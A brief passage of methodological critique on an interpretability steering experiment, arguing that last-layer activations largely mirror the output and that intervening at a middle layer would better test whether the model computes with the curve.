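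Their steering experiment also used activations from the last layer, which the model converts into probabilities with only a normalisation and one matrix multiplication, so these activations almost inevitably mirror the output. The result shows how to control the output precisely, but the same intervention at a middle layer would be a stronger test of whether the model computes with the curve.
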